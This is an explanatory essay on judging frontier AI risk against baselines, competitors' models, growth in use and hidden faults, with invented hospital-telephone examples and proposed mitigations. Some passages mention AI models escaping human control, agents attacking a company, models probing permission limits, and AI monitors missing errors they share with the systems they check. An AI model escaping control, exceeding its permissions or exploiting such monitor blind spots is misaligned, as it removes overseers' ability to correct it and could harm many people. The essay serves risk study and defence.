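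Using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this growth could be exponential and raises particular concern about models that anyone can download. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that risk could rise across the whole industry without anybody detecting it.

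This is quite likely for rare harms, because small increases are very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, testers would need to observe about 6,400 failures of the old version and slightly more of the new one. To detect the 63% rise between the original and the tenth release, they would need only about 50 failures of the original. A developer who keeps the original version as a second baseline may therefore discover a trend that no comparison between neighbouring versions could have revealed.

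Tolerances in medicine raise the same problem. The MASAI breast-screening trial allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, which was reasonable for one trial. But if a hospital tested each later version only against its predecessor and allowed another 20% each time, after five versions the permitted rate could be about two and a half times the original. Comparing every version with two radiologists would prevent this.

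### When a competitor's model is the baseline

If a competitor has already released a dangerous model, strict safeguards on a similar one may do little good. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework for their most advanced models, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models:

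| Company | How competitors' models could matter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust its security if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
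| Meta | It would rate a model "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It would count only what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | It would count only help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's rule, read literally, has an odd result when two companies' models could each enable the same attack. Neither model would be critical, because the attack could go ahead with the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

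Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the other developer had acted as described, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of "severe harm". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines this as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI would also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they were stronger. The clause still drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it in April 2025, Fortune reported.

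A company that wants to use such a clause honestly has to make three judgements, according to Williams and colleagues.

The company must first decide whether the competitor's model has the dangerous ability. This is difficult even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. For someone else's model, a company may have to rely on published claims, which can be exaggerated.

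The company must then decide whether its competitor's safeguards are weaker. This is hard to judge because some safeguards are secret, and others are invisible from outside because the developer applied them before release. Two companies may also get equal protection from different methods. A company that underestimates its competitor's safeguards could lower its own in the mistaken belief that it is only matching them.

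Finally, it must decide that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk, and this depends on the harm. Suppose 100 criminals want help with a cyberattack, but only 20 know that some obscure model will provide it. If a famous chatbot stops refusing, the other 80 can get help too. The total risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals already know about the competitor's unsafe model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since one model may be good at what the other does badly.

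The argument is weaker still for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to suicidal people harms its own users, and a competitor's equally bad chatbot does not protect them. If both companies drop their safeguards, more people are exposed than if only one does. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Several escaped models might also help one another.

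Williams and colleagues expect two bad results if companies use such clauses widely. One careless company could cause all the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or many small reductions could add up without anyone noticing. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's makes the first less likely but doesn't prevent it, because the least careful company still sets the level the others must exceed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a further danger. If companies count what they *expect* competitors to do, each may behave recklessly because it predicts that the others will.

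The law does not clearly forbid this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models seems to let a company judge its security against that of openly available models, but Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether a company may judge safety the same way.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have changed since

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it replaced this with the broader clause in the table. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this approach with one that separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole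 industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. As of July, Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, sees the change as abandoning Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop.

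Under version 3.4, Anthropic's commitments still depend on its competitors, but differently. Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In the situation people worry about most, with a careless competitor close behind, Anthropic doesn't commit to waiting and says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

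The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to justify a release by pointing to competitors. For each type of catastrophe, Anthropic must report the absolute risk that remains after its precautions. If it thinks the industry's risk is high and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how the comparison with competitors affected its decision and what it did to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve the report. A footnote gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for judging whether a model can replace rare experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic can therefore use a baseline from before today's AI models to decide that a model is dangerous, and still argue for releasing it because competitors' models already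 pose similar risks.

OpenAI's position is less settled. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, it said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework, whose clause on competitors dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards, which is a stricter test than doing better than a competitor. Anyone relying on the clause would need to check whether the rewritten framework keeps it.

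### Judging developers one at a time

Some critics reject marginal risk as a standard when the possible harm is a catastrophe. If a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, finding an equally careless laboratory in the next town does not make its conduct acceptable. The critics also point out that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by dividing its progress into smaller steps, and that there are only a handful of leading AI developers. If ten of them share a risk of human extinction equally, a tenth of that risk may still be far too much for one company to impose.

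Biologists sometimes reason in the way the critics dislike. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may think another laboratory adds fairly little risk. But strict regulation limits how careless any of those laboratories can be, and AI developers face much less of it.

A calculation shows where judging developers separately goes wrong. Suppose each of several developers independently has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and each is equally likely to be first. There is a 10% chance that the first developer has made its system safe, in which case it prevents later disasters, and a 90% chance that it has not. With n developers, the chance of disaster is

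(1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

A third developer that treats the other two as given will conclude that it adds only 2.88 percentage points to an 86.4% chance of disaster. That is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to quit alone. But all three developers are identical, so each can make the same calculation about the other two. Their three contributions add up to 8.64 points, yet if all three stopped together, the risk would fall by 89.28 points. A regulator who judged the developers one at a time would therefore miss most of the risk.

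Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has breathed asbestos in five mines. Exposure in any two of them would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure in its mine. Some courts would hold every owner liable anyway, since otherwise nobody would have to pay.

The example can also support Anthropic's argument that a careful developer improves the outcome by taking part. If the third developer had a 30% chance of making its system safe, against 10% for the others, its arrival would lower the chance of disaster from 86.4% to about 82.7%. Its arrival would leave the risk unchanged if its chance were about 19%, nearly twice that of its competitors, and any higher chance would reduce the risk.

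This argument deserves more weight than the claim that one more careless company makes little difference, but it is hard to check. Nobody can measure the 10%, the 19% or the 30%, least of all for opaque systems, and each developer has an interest in believing that it is the careful one. The model also assumes that a third competitor doesn't make the other two hurry. If it did, the third developer would have to be safer still to leave the overall risk unchanged. Stopping together would remove the whole risk, so the good that one careful developer might do is no reason for the others to avoid an agreement to stop.

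### What railways do differently

Comparing a new system with an existing one has precedent. European transport regulation has a principle, familiar from railways, called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". According to a description quoted by Williams and colleagues, a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art".

The railway principle compares each new signalling system with the one it replaces, but it does not let risk rise gradually. Each system must be at least as safe as the last, so even ten replacements in a row permit no increase in risk. The 5% rule for AI models permitted a 63% increase because it tolerated a small increase at each step. In practice, engineers can still mistake a small increase for none, so they too have reason to compare a new system with earlier ones as well as the last.

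The system is also compared with the state of the art, which is a demanding standard. A railway can't justify a worse signalling system by pointing to another railway whose signals are worse still. Williams and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

AI developers could adopt the principle for some uses. For example, a hospital could require that each new version of its chatbot give no more wrong answers overall than the hospital's safest current method. This would allow a version that is somewhat worse at one thing if it is sufficiently better at another, whereas a rule against any new kind of error would block many improvements. But the overall figure could hide a serious loss for a small group, such as patients who ask in a minority language, so the hospital should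 check their results separately.

The principle is less useful for a model with abilities that no earlier system had. An engineer can compare new signals with old ones because both do the same job and people have counted accidents for decades. No existing system does the job of a general-purpose model, and there is no accident record for the catastrophes people fear from one. New signals also usually replace the old ones, whereas a new AI model is often used alongside the systems already on the market.

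### What a relative judgement must specify

The hospital could replace "The chatbot is safer than the alternative" with a claim that somebody can check: "From January to December, version 3 of the chatbot will answer adult patients' questions without a pharmacist's review. It will give no more than 49 seriously wrong answers per million questions, which was the rate for the sources our patients used before we introduced it."

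The hospital names the version so that the developer can't rely on an older version's record. It defines the baseline as what patients were actually using at a fixed time, so a worse product on the market next year won't lower the standard. It states the harm as a number of wrong answers because a percentage wouldn't show how many patients are affected. The dates and conditions of use matter because, as *CENTRY* (2026) emphasises, risk is an amount of expected harm over a stated period, and the same model can be riskier in some conditions than in others. For example, a chatbot may meet the standard for adults but not for children.

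The hospital also has to say how much uncertainty it will accept. If version 3 gave 40 wrong answers in a trial of a million questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 29 to 54 per million, so the trial would not quite show that the chatbot meets the limit of 49. The hospital could ask for a larger trial, or accept a small margin and subtract it from any future allowance. It should not treat a finding of no significant difference as proof that there is no difference.

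If a company's judgement depends on a competitor's model, the company should publish its evidence for all three judgements that Williams and colleagues describe, and let someone without a stake in the release check them. It should also report the total change in risk since a fixed date, including the part other companies caused.

Even a complete comparison doesn't show whether the baseline risk was acceptable. If the sources patients used before led to deaths, a chatbot that only matches them will lead to deaths at the same rate. The hospital needs to state the absolute risk alongside the marginal risk. For harms that could be catastrophic, it also needs a fixed limit on absolute risk that applies however the chatbot compares with the baseline.

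## Adding up the risk over all uses

A hospital that has compared a chatbot with its patients' other sources knows how much risk each answer adds or removes. The effect on a country also depends on how many questions people ask and whether the wrong answers come one at a time or all at once.

### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

Suppose nurses on a national telephone line decide a million times a year whether a caller needs urgent treatment. They make one serious error in 10,000 decisions, or 100 a year. An opaque AI system makes serious errors half as often. If it takes over the nurses' decisions and nothing else changes, serious errors fall to 50 a year. (All the figures for this telephone line are invented.)

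But the system costs almost nothing per call, and callers no longer wait in a queue. People start calling about problems they would once have left until the next day, and the line soon handles five million calls a year. At one error in 20,000 calls, the system makes 250 errors a year, two and a half times as many as the nurses made.

The number of errors is the number of decisions multiplied by the error rate. If use grows by a factor g, the total stays the same when

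g × new error rate = old error rate

so the break-even growth is the old rate divided by the new one. Here that is (1/10,000) ÷ (1/20,000) = 2. Below two million calls a year the system reduces the number of errors, and above two million it increases it. The same formula shows how good a system has to be. A health service that expects five times as many calls needs one that errs at most once in 50,000 decisions.

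*Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geary and Danks, 2019) makes this argument about driverless cars. In its example, people drive 3 trillion miles a year and one person dies for every 100 million miles, so 30,000 people die each year. Cars that were 10% safer would save 3,000 lives a year if people drove the same distance. But if people drove 20% more, 32,400 would die, 2,400 more than before. The safer cars would reduce total deaths only if driving grew by less than about 11%.

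Geary and Danks expect people to travel more because driverless cars would carry those who can't drive, such as many blind people, and because passengers could work or sleep on the way. They don't claim to know how much more. They also accept that a society might knowingly tolerate some extra deaths for that freedom, so a rise in total risk doesn't settle whether to allow the cars, though it does mean that nobody should advertise them as saving lives.

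### When the extra uses replace neglect

The 250 errors look bad partly because the calculation leaves out what would have happened to the extra callers if they hadn't called. Some of them would have taken an aspirin for chest pain and gone to bed.

Let h be the chance that each of the four million extra callers would have come to serious harm without the line, and suppose that correct advice prevents this harm. The total without the system is then 100 + 4,000,000 × h, compared with 250 with it. The totals are equal when h is 150 ÷ 4,000,000, or about one in 26,700.

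| Extra callers who would have come to harm | Serious harms without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 900 | 250 |
| 1 in 26,700 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 140 | 250 |

So the same system, with the same error rate and the same number of calls, can prevent 650 harms or cause 110. The result again depends on the baseline, this time for people who had no nurse to ask. The health service could estimate h before buying the system, for example by finding out what happened to people who hung up while waiting for a nurse.

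### Adding a fault that testing has not found

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the system has a hidden fault, which would make an extra one in 100 decisions go wrong. The expected number of additional errors is

5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 500

which is twice the number of known errors.

| | Decisions a year | Known errors | Expected errors from a hidden fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1 million | 100 | not counted | 100 |
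| System, same use | 1 million | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| System, five times the use | 5 million | 250 | 500 | 750 |

With the hidden fault included, the system is worse than the nurses even if the number of calls doesn't grow.

An error in every hundred decisions would normally show up within a few hundred tests, so a fault this large can stay hidden only if the tests don't trigger it. For example, the system might misjudge the early symptoms of an infection that hasn't yet reached the country. All the test calls are about illnesses people already have, so a million of them without a failure wouldn't change the 1%.

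This is why the lack of an interpretability guarantee matters most for hidden faults. The health service can measure the rate of known errors by counting them, and seeing inside the system would add little. It can't count errors that nothing has yet triggered, but inspecting the system might reveal their cause in advance.

Even an imperfect inspection could change the decision. The invented check described earlier caught 60% of faulty models and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones. If the system passed it, the chance of a hidden fault would fall from 1% to about 0.42%. Over the nurses' million calls, the expected errors from the fault would drop from 100 to 42 and the total from 150 to 92, slightly fewer than the nurses' 100. Today's tools probably couldn't match this check, because the prompts that inspectors run may not trigger the fault either.

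This method is open to the objection that anyone can condemn any system by imagining a big enough fault. The result also depends on how likely the fault is. If the chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, the hidden fault would add only 50 expected errors over five million calls, and the known errors would matter more. Nobody can measure this chance, so it is better to calculate how low it must be for the system to reduce expected errors. If the system only replaces the nurses, the chance must be below 0.5%. The health service can then ask whether anyone has good reason to believe it is that low.

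People can share hidden faults too. For decades, doctors in many countries advised parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep, which raised the risk of cot death. A fair comparison should therefore include some chance that all the nurses have learned the same mistake. That chance is probably smaller for nurses who trained in different places and see different patients than for copies of one program.

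### What the average conceals

The hidden fault has a 99% chance of causing no errors and a 1% chance of causing 50,000. The average is 500 errors, but the fault never causes exactly that many. The 50,000 errors would be a *common-cause failure*, in which one shared fault causes many failures at the same time.

In a different system, each of the five million decisions might have its own separate one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong. That system would also average 500 errors a year, but in nearly every year the number would be between 450 and 550. Someone who looked only at the average would think the two systems equally dangerous.

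Fifty thousand errors can do more than a hundred times as much harm as 500. Hospitals across a country can absorb ten extra emergencies a week, but with nearly a thousand a week they would run out of beds, and people who had never called the line would die waiting for treatment. Errors that are harmless on their own can have the same effect. If the system sent everyone with a cough to hospital on the same day, no single caller would be much worse off, but the delay could kill someone having a heart attack.

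A good record is also less reassuring when errors share a cause. If errors are separate, the health service can use one ordinary year to get a good estimate of the next year's errors. But ten excellent years without an epidemic show almost nothing about a fault that only an epidemic triggers.

Waymo's cars are a mild example. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that the company recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026 after some of them entered closed construction zones on motorways. There were 13 reported incidents, with no crashes or injuries. Any car running the same software could presumably have made the same mistake, but few encountered a closed motorway. An advantage of shared software is that a single repair can fix every car, whereas retraining every nurse in a country would take much longer.

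The health service might protect itself by splitting the calls evenly between two suppliers' systems. If each system independently has a 1% chance of the fault, the expected number of errors is still 500, but the chance of 50,000 errors falls from 1% to 0.01%. The chance of 25,000 errors is about 2%. This protection works only if the two systems don't have the same faults.

### Different language models make the same mistakes

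Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that their wrong answers were systematically correlated, and used the pattern to sort models into families. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the correlation on a much larger scale, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

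Two good models will agree most of the time because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
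| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same basic design. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

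These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't mean that when one model fails there is a 60% chance that another will too. The comparison with random guessing also exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who misunderstand a question often choose the same wrong answer too. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

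Two other 2025 papers that Kim and colleagues cite make it harder to attribute the whole effect to tempting answers. Goel and colleagues used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

All these measurements are of models that newer ones have replaced, and none concerns a rare, dangerous fault, but they still give the health service good reason not to treat two suppliers' systems as independent. If the second system had the fault whenever the first did, splitting the calls between them would give no protection. If it had the fault in half of those cases, the chance of 50,000 errors would be one in 200, fifty times higher than with independent systems. Two excellent systems may also be less independent than two good ones.

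The same problem affects AI systems that check other AI systems. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader scored too high because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct. A monitor chosen for its accuracy could miss the errors that the monitored system is most likely to make.

### Can a shared system do harm without a fault?

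Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even under normal conditions.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each can rank the applicants using its own staff or buy a ranking from a supplier. The bought ranking is more accurate, but both firms get the same one. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. Suppose the bought ranking puts the best applicant, A, first but wrongly puts C ahead of B. If both firms use it, they hire A and C. If the second firm had relied on its own staff, who preferred B to C,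 it would have hired B instead.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both firms can end up buying the ranking even though they would do better if neither did. If the bought ranking is exactly as accurate as the firms' own, a firm whose competitor buys it does better using its own staff, because their independent choice is better on average than the second name on the competitor's list. This advantage shrinks as the bought ranking gets more accurate, until the firm does equally well either way.

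At that point, the firm would do better if its competitor also used its own staff, since a less accurate competitor is more likely to leave a good applicant behind. The competitor is in the same position, so both would gain if neither bought the ranking. If the ranking becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm is better off buying it whatever the other does, but together they still hire worse people than they would without it.

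The proof shows that such a level of accuracy exists, but not that real products are at that level. A shared ranking that is accurate enough improves hiring for everyone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It does not establish how large the loss can be in some other models of algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument also depends on firms competing for the same people, which nurses on a telephone line don't do.

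Kim and colleagues tested the theory by having 20 language models score real CVs against real job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model ranked highest for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, fewer than one applicant in 300 would have been rejected by all 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were rejected by all 20. Some were no doubt unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom the models undervalued for a bad reason would have had few other chances.

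The results were different when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who got jobs were happiest with them when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models. In ordinary hiring, the accuracy of the best models can therefore matter more than variety. This is weak evidence about hidden faults, because variety mainly helps in the rare cases when the best models are all wrong.

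### Forecasting failures that are too rare for a test

Some failures are so rare that a test will probably miss them, but so many people use AI that they happen every day. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them met a one-in-a-million risk of a serious failure once a week, there would be

1,200,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,200

failures a week, or more than 60,000 a year. One person's risk over a year would be only about one in 19,000. A developer who tested 10,000 conversations before release would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one such failure. By the rule of three, ruling out that failure rate would take three million clean trials.

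*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses 9,999 times may still get a dangerous answer on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that each prompt produces the bad behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as they try more prompts.

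For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts does so once in 100. The logarithm of the probability has halved, from −4 to −2. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will succeed once in 10 attempts and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 3. In symbols, with n prompts and a highest probability p,

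−log p = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are numbers that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. This lets a developer predict that somebody will find a prompt that works reliably before anyone has found one. The developer can also use the estimated probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one dangerous answer among all the uses:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

This chance can be high even if every individual probability is low.

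Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with up to 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% were. The method erred on the cautious side more often than a simpler statistical method did, underestimating the risk 34% of the time compared with 72%. In a less hostile setting, it also forecast fairly well whether one of many sets of instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

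Forecasting an event nobody has seen to within a factor of ten is impressive, but it may not be accurate enough to decide whether to deploy. If a forecast of 50 errors on the telephone line were off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from 5 to 500. The nurses make 100, so the system could be either better or worse than they are. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their test, and going from 1,000 prompts to 1.2 billion is an increase of more than a millionfold. They think the same method would extend to billions of uses, but they didn't have the resources to check.

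The method helps with rare behaviours that somebody has already thought of, because researchers need to know what counts as a dangerous answer before they can estimate its probability. The test prompts must also resemble the ones people will send later. If a new infection changes what callers describe, or an attacker invents a new trick, the riskiest prompts may be ones no test sample would have contained. So the method can improve a developer's estimate of known types of failure, but it leaves the hidden-fault term about as uncertain as before.

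### The case for deploying early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND concluded that driverless cars should be deployed before they are much better than human drivers.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that calculates road deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. Its user chooses how far people will drive, how quickly they will adopt the new cars, how much more they will travel because of them, how safe the cars are at first and how fast they improve. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the resulting futures:

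| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions. RAND reports that introducing the cars early saved more lives than waiting under most of them in the short term and under all of them in the long term. The main reason is that the early cars prevent some deaths during the 20 years of waiting. They also improve faster, because they learn from the miles they drive.

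Suppose the system on the telephone line starts out only 10% better than the nurses, improves steadily until it is 90% better after 15 years, and takes only their million calls. Deploying it immediately instead of waiting 20 years prevents 1,200 errors over that period. If the hidden fault, which has a 1% chance of existing, would cause errors for one year before somebody repaired it, it adds 100 expected errors. Early deployment is still far better than waiting.

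But if cheap calls raise the number to five million from the start, the same system makes 2,000 more errors over those 20 years than the nurses would have. It makes more errors each year than they would have until it is 80% better, which takes about 13 years. This assumes that going without the extra calls wouldn't have harmed anyone.

Kalra and Groves allow for extra travel in their model, but Geary and Danks criticise them for mostly emphasising futures in which people drive the same amount or less. The problem is bigger for general-purpose AI, because people can spend only so many hours a day in a car, whereas a program can consult a language model thousands of times an hour without anyone asking it to. Nobody has a complete list of the uses to count, either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers need to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and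 that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Someone also has to know how safe the system is at the start. This is hard even for cars, as Kalra and Paddock showed when they calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, says that companies other than Waymo publish little or nothing about how far their driverless cars travel, and that no national rule requires them to. A claim that a general-purpose model is "10% safer than people" would be even harder to check.

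General-purpose AI is also less certain to get safer with use. Developers can fix the failures that users report, and a chatbot may well improve at common tasks. But developers can't learn from failures that nobody notices, and bad advice is much easier to miss than a crash. New models also gain new abilities, which create new ways to do harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder.

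For catastrophic risk, the most important assumption is that people can learn from failures and carry on. Road deaths mostly happen a few at a time, so multiplying an average death rate by the number of miles gives a reasonable total. RAND recognises one way a single failure could have wider effects, in that public anger over one crash might halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than the crash did. If a fault in a widely used AI system disabled power grids or helped someone start a pandemic, the harm could be too great for later improvements to make up for it.

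So Kalra and Groves's argument is strongest for systems whose use stays limited, whose errors people can count and whose faults they can repair in time. It gives little support for releasing a general-purpose model to everyone as soon as it is slightly better than people on average. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles when the research came out, and says this did not influence the research.

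Kalra thought the best time to introduce driverless cars was probably somewhere between the two futures in the table. Waymo expanded gradually. IIHS cites company figures showing that Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020, about as far as half a dozen Americans drive in a year. By 2024 they were driving 20.9 million miles a year. A hidden fault in the 2020 software could have hurt only the few people those cars came across.

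## Restricting use so that total risk does not rise

With the AI system, the telephone line in the previous section would make an expected 750 serious errors a year, 250 of them known and 500 from a possible hidden fault. The nurses made 100 a year. These figures are still invented, and the comparison assumes that the extra callers would have come to no harm without the line. The health service could give up the system, but it could also limit what the system does, check its decisions, or stop it when something goes wrong. These three measures reduce different parts of the total, so the health service has to know which part each one affects.

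### Limits on what the system may do

The health service could let the system handle only minor complaints such as sprains. A hidden fault in how it judges a new infection can't do much harm if it never judges infections. Everyone else would have to wait for a nurse, though. The limit also fails if the system answers calls outside its range, for example by treating a stiff neck as a strain when it is a symptom of the infection. Nurses could check for this by listening to a random sample of calls. If they heard 3,000 and found none outside the range, the share would probably be below one in a thousand, which could still mean nearly 2,000 such calls in two million.

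Another option is to let the system take only actions that people can undo. It could send a caller to hospital without approval, but only a nurse could tell someone to stay at home, because a missed heart attack can't be reversed and a needless trip wastes only an afternoon. But thousands of needless trips on the same day could overwhelm the hospitals, so the service would have to track their total number as well as individual mistakes.

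Permissions determine what the system can do. If it can read a caller's medical record but not change a prescription, a fault can't directly alter anyone's medicines. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says more generally that potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. Restricting access is less convenient, because a nurse has to make each change the system suggests. Logs of blocked attempts would show whether the system repeatedly tries to exceed its permissions, and any successful attempt would mean that the limit had failed.

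A permission limit works regardless of the model's reasons for acting, so people can enforce it without understanding the model's internals. But it relies on the surrounding software having no vulnerabilities, which is hard to ensure when the model is very good at finding them.

### Checking decisions before they take effect

Suppose nurses check every decision before the caller hears it and catch 70% of the errors, including those from the hidden fault. That leaves 225 of the 750 errors, still more than twice the nurses' 100.

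Having nurses check each decision takes a lot of time. If they used to spend ten minutes on each of a million calls a year, they spent ten million minutes. Checking five million decisions at two minutes each would take just as long, so the service would help five times as many people but save no nursing time. Using a second AI system as the checker could save some nursing time, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

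The figure of 225 also depends on the nurses never turning a right decision into a serious error. If they did so once in 50,000 decisions, they would add 100 errors a year. The service could avoid most of these by letting the nurses raise the urgency of a decision but not lower it. Their mistakes would then mostly cause needless trips.

The service could test this check by mixing in invented calls with wrong advice and counting how many the nurses catch. The number of real decisions the nurses change is a poor substitute, because a drop could mean either that the system has improved or that the nurses have started approving everything.

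### Limits on how far a fault can spread

A cap of one million calls would cut the expected total from 750 errors to 150, because known and hidden errors both fall in proportion to use. It would also reduce the worst case, in which the fault exists and causes errors all year, from 50,000 errors to 10,000. But four million people would lose the service, and some may have nobody else to ask. The cap would also fail if clinics passed the system's advice on to patients who never called, so the service has to count the people who receive the advice rather than the calls.

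Staged access starts with a small group and adds more people as evidence accumulates. If the system begins with 1% of the calls, it handles about 960 a week. An active fault that spoils one decision in 100 would cause about ten serious errors a week, while nurses taking the same calls would make about one every ten weeks. Someone would probably notice the difference. However, everyone else has to wait for access, and if the infection that triggers the fault hasn't reached the country, the system will pass every stage with the fault still in it. It is a warning sign if a service moves to the next stage on a scheduled date without checking what happened in the last one.

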